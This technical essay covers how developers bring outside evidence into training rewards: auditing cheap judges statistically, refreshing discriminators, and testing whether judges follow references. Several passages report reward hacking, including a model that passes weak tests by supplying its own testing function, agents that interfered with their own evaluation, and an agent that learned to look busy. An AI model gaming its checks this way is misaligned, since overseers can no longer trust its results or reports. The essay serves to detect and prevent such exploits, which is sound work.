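The most direct way to bring outside evidence into training is to use the result of each check as the reward. AlphaProof does this with Lean's proof checks, and forecasting projects do it with the outcomes of events. The generator is then rewarded according to the evidence itself, not a model's opinion, but every sampled answer has to be checked. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained models directly on the scores of a stronger model, which stood in for a human expert. This took on the order of 100,000 scored answers. At ten minutes per answer, a human expert would need about eight years of full-time work to score that many.

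A developer can instead train the discriminator on a smaller set of outside labels, as DeepSeek did with experts' grades of proofs. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) describes a cheaper way to get such labels. An AI model labels the items for which its confidence is high, and experts label as many of the others as needed to reach a chosen accuracy for the whole set.

Labeled examples can also go into a judge's prompt, without any training, but then the mix of labels matters. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested this on answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples were labeled "correct", the judge's acceptance rate rose as much as 29.5 points above the human consensus. Examples mostly labeled "incorrect" had no comparable effect. Recent answers from a good generator are mostly correct, so a developer who pastes a random sample of them into the prompt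 could make the judge too lenient.

Some discriminators can call tools, such as a search engine or a Python interpreter, while they judge. This lets them check more kinds of claims than a fixed check can. But the discriminator has to pick a suitable tool and accept its result, even when the result contradicts what the model learned in training.

Outside evidence can also filter the generator's training data. Yi and colleagues favour yes-or-no filters because these judgements are easier to collect and less noisy than numerical scores. However, repeated filtering pushes the generator towards the filter's bias.

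Finally, a developer can score every answer with a judge that takes little compute, and audit a small random sample with the outside check to estimate how often the judge is wrong.

The sources of evidence differ in what they can check and how they fail:

| Source | Coverage | Cost per check | Delay | Typical error | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | Questions that someone has already answered | Very low once collected | None | Wrong or ambiguous answer keys | Whoever writes or stores the key |
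| Retrieved documents | Published facts | Low to moderate | Seconds | Missing pages, copied mistakes, misreadings | Anyone who can publish a page |
| Proof checkers | Formal statements | Low, apart from translation | Usually seconds to minutes | Mistranslated statements | Whoever writes the statement |
| Program tests | Code with a known purpose | Low | Seconds to minutes | Inputs that no test covers | Anyone who can edit the test files |
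| Outcomes of events | Events that resolve clearly | Low | None for past events, days to years for new ones | Noise, leaks, wrong resolutions | People who can influence the event or its reporting |
| Measurements | Physical quantities | Low for a sensor, high for an experiment | Seconds to months | Noise, or measuring the wrong quantity | Whoever controls the instrument or its surroundings |
| Expert checks | Whatever an expert can judge | High | Minutes to days | Inattention, persuasive mistakes | The expert, or whoever prepares the material |

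*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) analyses a less obvious weakness of human checks. Suppose an AI assistant proposes labels that are right 98% of the time, and the developer pays human checkers for accuracy. A checker who reads every item carefully earns at most about 2% more than one who approves everything. Mixing in items with planted errors would reveal which checkers read carefully.

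### Correcting a cheap judge with an audit

Suppose a judge accepts 82% of 10,000 answers from a generator. People then check another 200 answers, chosen at random from the same source, and find that 68% are correct. The judge accepts 80% of those 200, so it overestimates accuracy by about 12 points. The corrected estimate of the generator's accuracy is 82 − 12 = 70%.

This method is called prediction-powered inference, and Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, apply it to language models that act as judges. With $\hat Y$ for the judge's verdict and $Y$ for the true label (each 1 or 0), the estimate is

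$$\hat\theta = \text{average of } \hat Y \text{ on all 10,000} \;-\; \text{average of } (\hat Y - Y) \text{ on the 200}.$$

Its precision depends on how often the judge and the checkers disagree. If the judge wrongly accepts 14% of the checked answers and wrongly rejects 2%, which produces the 12-point gap, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.82\times 0.18}{10{,}000}+\frac{0.14+0.02-0.12^2}{200}}\approx 0.027,$$

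or 2.7 points. The 200 checks alone would give an estimate of 68% with a standard error of 3.3 points. To reach 2.7 points without the judge, people would have to check about 90 more answers. Nearly all the remaining noise comes from the second fraction, so having the judge score a million answers instead of 10,000 would hardly help.

The judge's score alone, 82%, would look much more precise because its standard error is only 0.4 points, but it is 12 points too high. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) shows in simulations that uncorrected judge scores lead to false discoveries, such as an apparent difference between two equally good models, while corrected scores keep such errors near the intended rate. The correction needs enough labels, and the paper's software reports no result with fewer than 15.

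Giving the judge's verdicts less weight can make the estimate more precise. In this example the best weight is 0.71 instead of 1, which moves the estimate to 69.4% and lowers the standard error to 2.6 points. The lower weight also protects against a very noisy judge. Without it, the correction would be less precise than the checks alone if the judge disagreed with the checkers on more than about a fifth of the answers, equally often in each direction.

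An older method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, corrects the judge's overall acceptance rate using its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. Dividing by Youden's index, which is 0.53 here, magnifies the noise. The estimate is about 72%, with a standard error of about 4 points. Chen and colleagues prove that this method is always less precise than prediction-powered inference in large samples.

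### Why the checks must be random

The correction assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on the checked answers as on the others. Suppose the judge has high confidence in half its verdicts and low confidence in the rest. In the high-confidence half, it wrongly accepts 4% of answers and wrongly rejects none, while in the low-confidence half it wrongly accepts 24% and wrongly rejects 4%. These average to the error rates in the example above. If people check only low-confidence answers, they find the judge 20 points too generous and estimate 62%, whereas checking only high-confidence answers leads them to estimate 78%.

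Another reason to check answers at random during training is that every kind of answer can then be checked. If the checks always fall on the same kind, training pushes the generator to make its mistakes in other kinds, where they don't reduce its reward.

Targeting doesn't have to bias the estimate, as long as every answer has a known chance of being checked. The developer could draw 143 of the 200 checks at random from the unsure half and 57 from the sure half, work out the judge's excess in each half, and average the two. This lowers the standard error from 2.7 points to about 2.5. But if the judge's confidence is misleading and most of its errors are in the sure half, the same split raises the standard error to about 3.4 points, and the developer would do better to ignore the judge's confidence when choosing what to check.

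*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) describes the same risk. Targeted labelling gives more precise estimates than uniform sampling when a model's uncertainty reflects its real errors, and noisier ones when it doesn't. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, address the problem by learning from data how strongly to favour uncertain items.

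Targeting may also make no difference. To choose a few examples for a judge's prompt, Ye and Benton compared random selection with picking the answers on which the judge's repeated scores varied most, and with picking those on which the judge and the expert disagreed most. Neither alternative made the judge agree better with the expert than random selection did.

Extra targeted checks are most useful for rare but serious errors. An error that affects one answer in 100 has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 200 random checks, but an error that affects one in 1,000 has only an 18% chance. A developer who suspects such an error should run targeted checks for it and exclude those checks from the estimate of overall accuracy.

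### Turning an audit into a reward

To improve training, the audit has to change the rewards of particular answers. If the judge is 12 points too generous and the developer subtracts 0.12 from every reward, nothing changes, because the algorithm already subtracts each group's average.

Ordinary training records can't replace outside evidence. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this by comparing a world where every answer the verifier accepts is correct with one where some accepted answers are wrong. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both worlds, so training produces the same answers, rewards and gradients. No monitor that reads only these records can tell the two worlds apart.

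The researchers demonstrated the problem with a small model that had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that gave an answer with those two right and earlier ones wrong. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then audited accepted answers during training and lowered the probability of the errors they found. They removed any part of this adjustment that would change the overall acceptance rate, so that probability would move from wrong accepted answers to right ones. After this training, 97.2% of test answers were correct when they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter.

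Random audits don't always work well. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a weak test that it could pass without solving the problem. An answer earned a reward of 3.5 if it passed and 0.5 if it failed but was well formed. The team audited about a third of the passing answers with a complete set of tests, and any that failed the audit got −2.5. When the team picked individual answers to audit at random, between 46% and 56% of all answers late in training passed the weak test without being correct, compared with 53% without audits.

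The penalty was too small for that audit rate. Before rescaling, a wrong answer that passes the weak test has an expected reward of

$$0.67\times 3.5 + 0.33\times(-2.5)\approx 1.5,$$

three times the reward for an honest failure. With this penalty, random audits would have to cover half of the passing answers before cheating stopped paying better than failing.

A developer can make up for a low audit rate with a larger penalty. If a pass earns 1 and an audit catches a wrong answer one time in four, a penalty of −3 brings the average reward for a wrong answer to zero. Li and colleagues tried this kind of correction on an arithmetic task, penalizing caught cheating more heavily than an honest failure. It suppressed the cheating, but large, rare penalties make updates noisy, and the trained model scored 6 to 12 points lower on new problems than one trained with targeted audits. The correction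 failed when the team divided rewards by the group's standard deviation, because a single large penalty then has hardly more effect than a small one.

Their targeted method audits whole groups of answers to the same question, starting with the groups in which the fewest answers pass, because an undeserved pass does the most damage there. In a group of 16, a passing answer gets a rescaled score of 3.75 if it is the only one that passes, but 0.56 if 12 pass. On the programming problems, the method nearly eliminated the cheating within about ten steps in all three runs, using about half as many audits as random selection. On the arithmetic task, accuracy on new problems stayed within about two points of the accuracy achieved by auditing every passing answer, with 28% as much auditing.

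On the programming problems, the method worked when the budget covered 20% of passing answers but not when it covered 10%. It also relies on cheating being concentrated in groups where few answers pass, which is no longer true once cheating spreads. The runs lasted only 40 steps, and the team assumed that the stronger check made no mistakes. Since the audited groups aren't a random sample, the developer still needs separate random checks to estimate the generator's accuracy.

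### Fresh labels for a changing generator

A discriminator learns from answers that the generator wrote at one point in training. The generator then changes, and the discriminator must judge answers unlike those it learned from. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reduces the mismatch by retraining the reward model with more weight on old answers that the current generator is likely to give. If a style of answer has grown from 1% of the output to 50%, each old example of it counts 50 times as much. But a set of 1,000 old labels contains only about ten such examples, and none of a style that the generator began using later.

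In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when the discriminator stays fixed. They treated a large reward model's scores as the truth and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. As the generator diverged from its starting point, its true score rose with the square root of the divergence and then fell, even though its score from the fixed smaller model kept rising.

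Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the number of labels to this law. In their model, the true reward can rise by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers, $K$ the permitted divergence from the starting policy, $M$ the number of labelled comparisons and $p$ the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 0.01$, the logarithm is 8.7, so moving the generator further than that adds nothing to the limit of 4.2 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit only to 4.7.

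A formula of this shape accounted for at least 97% of the variation in experiments with three sizes of reward model. It assumes that the developer chooses which pairs to label without knowing anything about their quality. Fresh labels on a trained generator's answers break this assumption, so they may be more useful than the same number of old labels.

Ye and Benton tested fresh labels by training Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with another copy of Qwen3-8B as the discriminator and Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. When the discriminator was fixed, the expert's scores for the stories began to fall within a few hundred steps. The table shows each method's improvement as a share of the improvement from training directly on expert scores.

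| Discriminator | Expert labels | Improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | Only to decide when to stop | 8% |
| Prompt rewritten during training | About 3,000 in total | Up to 35% |
| Retrained during training, small budget | 3,000, then 1,500 every 500 steps | About 80% |
| Retrained during training, large budget | 20,000, then 10,000 every 800 steps | 100% |

The content of the labels mattered as well as their number. The retrained discriminators learned from the expert's written assessments. A discriminator trained only on the numerical scores, with as many labels as in the last row, failed within 200 steps of every update.

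The timing of an update matters too, because Ye and Benton found it hard to undo the damage once a generator had learned to exploit its discriminator. When they relied on prompts, they had the expert score 100 answers every 50 steps and updated the prompt if the scores fell noticeably. Regular audits could also show when an update is needed by tracking the gap between judge and checkers. But with 200 checks per audit, the difference between two gaps has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so a 5-point increase in the judge's leniency could be hard to distinguish from noise.

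Refreshing has limits too. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining slows the decline but brings smaller gains each time. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a repaired reward for a simulated glucose-monitoring task stopped working when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

Retraining can even reinforce a reward model's blind spot. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) explains in theory how this can happen even if every label is accurate. The developer labels answers that the generator produces, and the generator concentrates on answers that the reward model overrates. Training on those labels then changes the reward model in ways that preserve the mistake. The paper's small experiments suggest that this is most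 likely when the reward model is too simple to represent what people want. The paper proposes penalising the generator for its influence on the next reward model, which helped in a test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Labelling some answers from older versions or other models should also help, since the current generator doesn't produce those.

### Keeping the generator away from the evidence

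All these methods assume that the generator cannot choose, write or edit the evidence or the scoring. If it can, changing the evidence may be easier than giving a correct answer, and training will reward the change.

Li and colleagues deliberately broke this condition in their tasks, which made the cheating they studied possible. On the programming problems, a generator could supply its own version of the testing function, and the grader would run it. The generator had no access to the complete tests, so they could serve as an audit. Real systems have failed in this way too. In 2026, AI developers disclosed incidents in which agents interfered with their own evaluation.

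Some separation from the generator is easy to arrange. The grader can run on a different machine and use a fresh copy of the tests. A developer can save web pages before training, as Binary RAR did, and freeze the theorem statement before the prover starts. Search is harder to separate, because a query based on the generator's answer lets the generator influence which pages come back. It is safer to search for the question itself, or for the claim together with its opposite.

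The generator may invent the questions, as in Absolute Zero, or share its weights with the discriminator, as in the work by Cai and colleagues, if the evidence comes from elsewhere. The generator should be able to affect the verdict only by changing the quality of its answer.

Complete separation is impossible, because the discriminator has to read the answer, which can contain text that misleads it. Even a well-protected check doesn't cover everything. Li and colleagues warn that a stronger verifier that still misses some errors would push the generator towards those errors.

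### Wrong consensus and swapped evidence

A developer can test whether a discriminator tracks truth before using it in training. One test uses two groups of claims that the consensus endorses, one false and one true. A discriminator that copies the consensus accepts both groups at the same rate. One that accepts the true claims more often has information that the consensus lacks. The test needs the true claims because a discriminator that rejects almost everything would also do well on the false ones.

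The test doesn't need to be large. If a discriminator accepts 80% of 100 true claims and 40% of 100 false ones, the 40-point gap is more than six times its standard error. But the claims should be new, because corrections of famous misconceptions appear all over the web. A model may recognise those misconceptions from memory and still share less familiar errors with the generator.

A second test keeps the answer fixed and changes the evidence. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and told them to judge the candidate by the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. A judge that follows the reference should now accept a candidate that matches the wrong answer and reject the one it accepted before.

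| Accuracy on science questions | Original reference | Reference from another question | Plausible wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5–99.1% | 49.8% | 77.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 91.7–98.6% | 49.3% | 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 99.0–99.2% | 85.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6–99.4% | 95.3% | 98.1% |

A judge that ignored the reference and relied on memory would score 0% after the swap, because it would get both candidates wrong. One that rejected both candidates would score 50%. The scores near 50% therefore fit judges that reject answers that conflict with their memory, even when those answers match the reference. The drop almost disappeared when the new reference agreed with the judge's memory, so the judges could follow the instructions. Step-by-step reasoning prompts, worked examples and more detailed instructions didn't solve the problem.

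GPT-5 did much better, so the weakness isn't universal. The weakness matters because outside evidence is supposed to correct the judge's own beliefs. If a judge rejects evidence whenever it conflicts with those beliefs, it returns to the consensus on the questions where the evidence was needed.

A high score shows that the verdict depends on the evidence, but not that the evidence is reliable. A judge that follows every reference will also follow a false web page, so a judge that reads web pages needs a separate test of how it treats unreliable ones. Plausible replacement references make a fairer test than absurd ones, because a judge may be right to reject a politician's name in answer to a question about goalkeepers.

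### Events that no model remembers

To test whether a discriminator can use evidence on questions it can't answer from memory, the developer prepares equal numbers of true and false claims about events that happened after the training data ended. The discriminator judges each claim twice, first without news reports and then with them.

If accuracy is close to 50% without the reports and high with them, the reports are supplying the information. If it is high without them, the claims may be easy to guess, or the answers may have leaked. If accuracy stays low with the reports, the discriminator is failing to find, understand or accept the relevant passage. Swapping a date or a name in the report can help separate these causes.

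The test gives little information about older subjects, where a model may be confident but wrong. Swapped references test that situation directly, so a developer needs both tests.

### Rising reward and withheld labels

None of these tests shows what happens when a generator trains against the discriminator. To find out, the developer has to compare the training reward with accuracy on gold-labeled questions that neither model has seen.

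*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which an agent's reward kept rising while its accuracy on held-out questions fell from about 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9% at step 1,000. The agent had learned to look busy and produce well-formatted answers that seemed to rest on evidence. Allowing longer answers didn't help, because the fault was in the reward.

Reward can also rise because a model is memorising answers. Rahman and colleagues trained models on eight maths problems with correct answers. A small Llama model came within 1% of its highest reward after 55 steps, by which point it had gained 10.8 points on a standard maths test. A small Qwen model, which had previously been trained on more mathematics, took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. When they corrupted some of the labels, the Llama model's reward curves looked much the same however many were wrong. A reward that reaches its maximum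 quickly is therefore a warning sign of memorisation, even when the discriminator is exact.

Gold labels for a sample of the training questions help tell the two problems apart:

| Training reward | True accuracy on training questions | True accuracy on new questions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | The generator is learning the task |
| Rises | Rises | Stays flat | It is memorising answers |
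| Rises | Stays flat or falls | Stays flat or falls | It is exploiting the discriminator or memorising wrong labels |
| Stays flat | Stays flat | Stays flat | The discriminator may be rejecting right answers, or the task may be too hard |

A rise in accuracy on new questions may not be due to the discriminator, since some Qwen models improve even when trained on random rewards. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) therefore compares each discriminator with two other training runs, one with random rewards and one with an answer key. If accuracy ends at 40% with random rewards, 52% with the discriminator and 56% with the answer key, the discriminator has produced three quarters of the answer key's gain over random rewards. This comparison requires three training runs, but according to the paper, a discriminator's accuracy on a fixed benchmark is a poor predictor of the result of training.

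Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for each sampled answer, which let them calculate the update that any reward would cause on the same answers. Before training, a developer could use this method to check, with less compute than a training run, whether a discriminator's update points in the same direction as the update from gold labels. A poor match is good evidence against the discriminator, but a close match is weaker evidence for it, because majority voting also matched closely and still produced worse results than gold labels after training.

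The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) also recommends tracking individual answers that have an unusually high reward but weak support from independent checks. Reading these answers can reveal a new exploit while it is still too rare to affect the averages.

The withheld labels become a less reliable test if the developer keeps using them to make decisions. With 500 questions and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points. If 20 versions of a model were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would be nearly 4 points too high on average. Versions from the same run make similar errors, so the actual overestimate is smaller, but a final comparison should still use labels that played no part in choosing the model.
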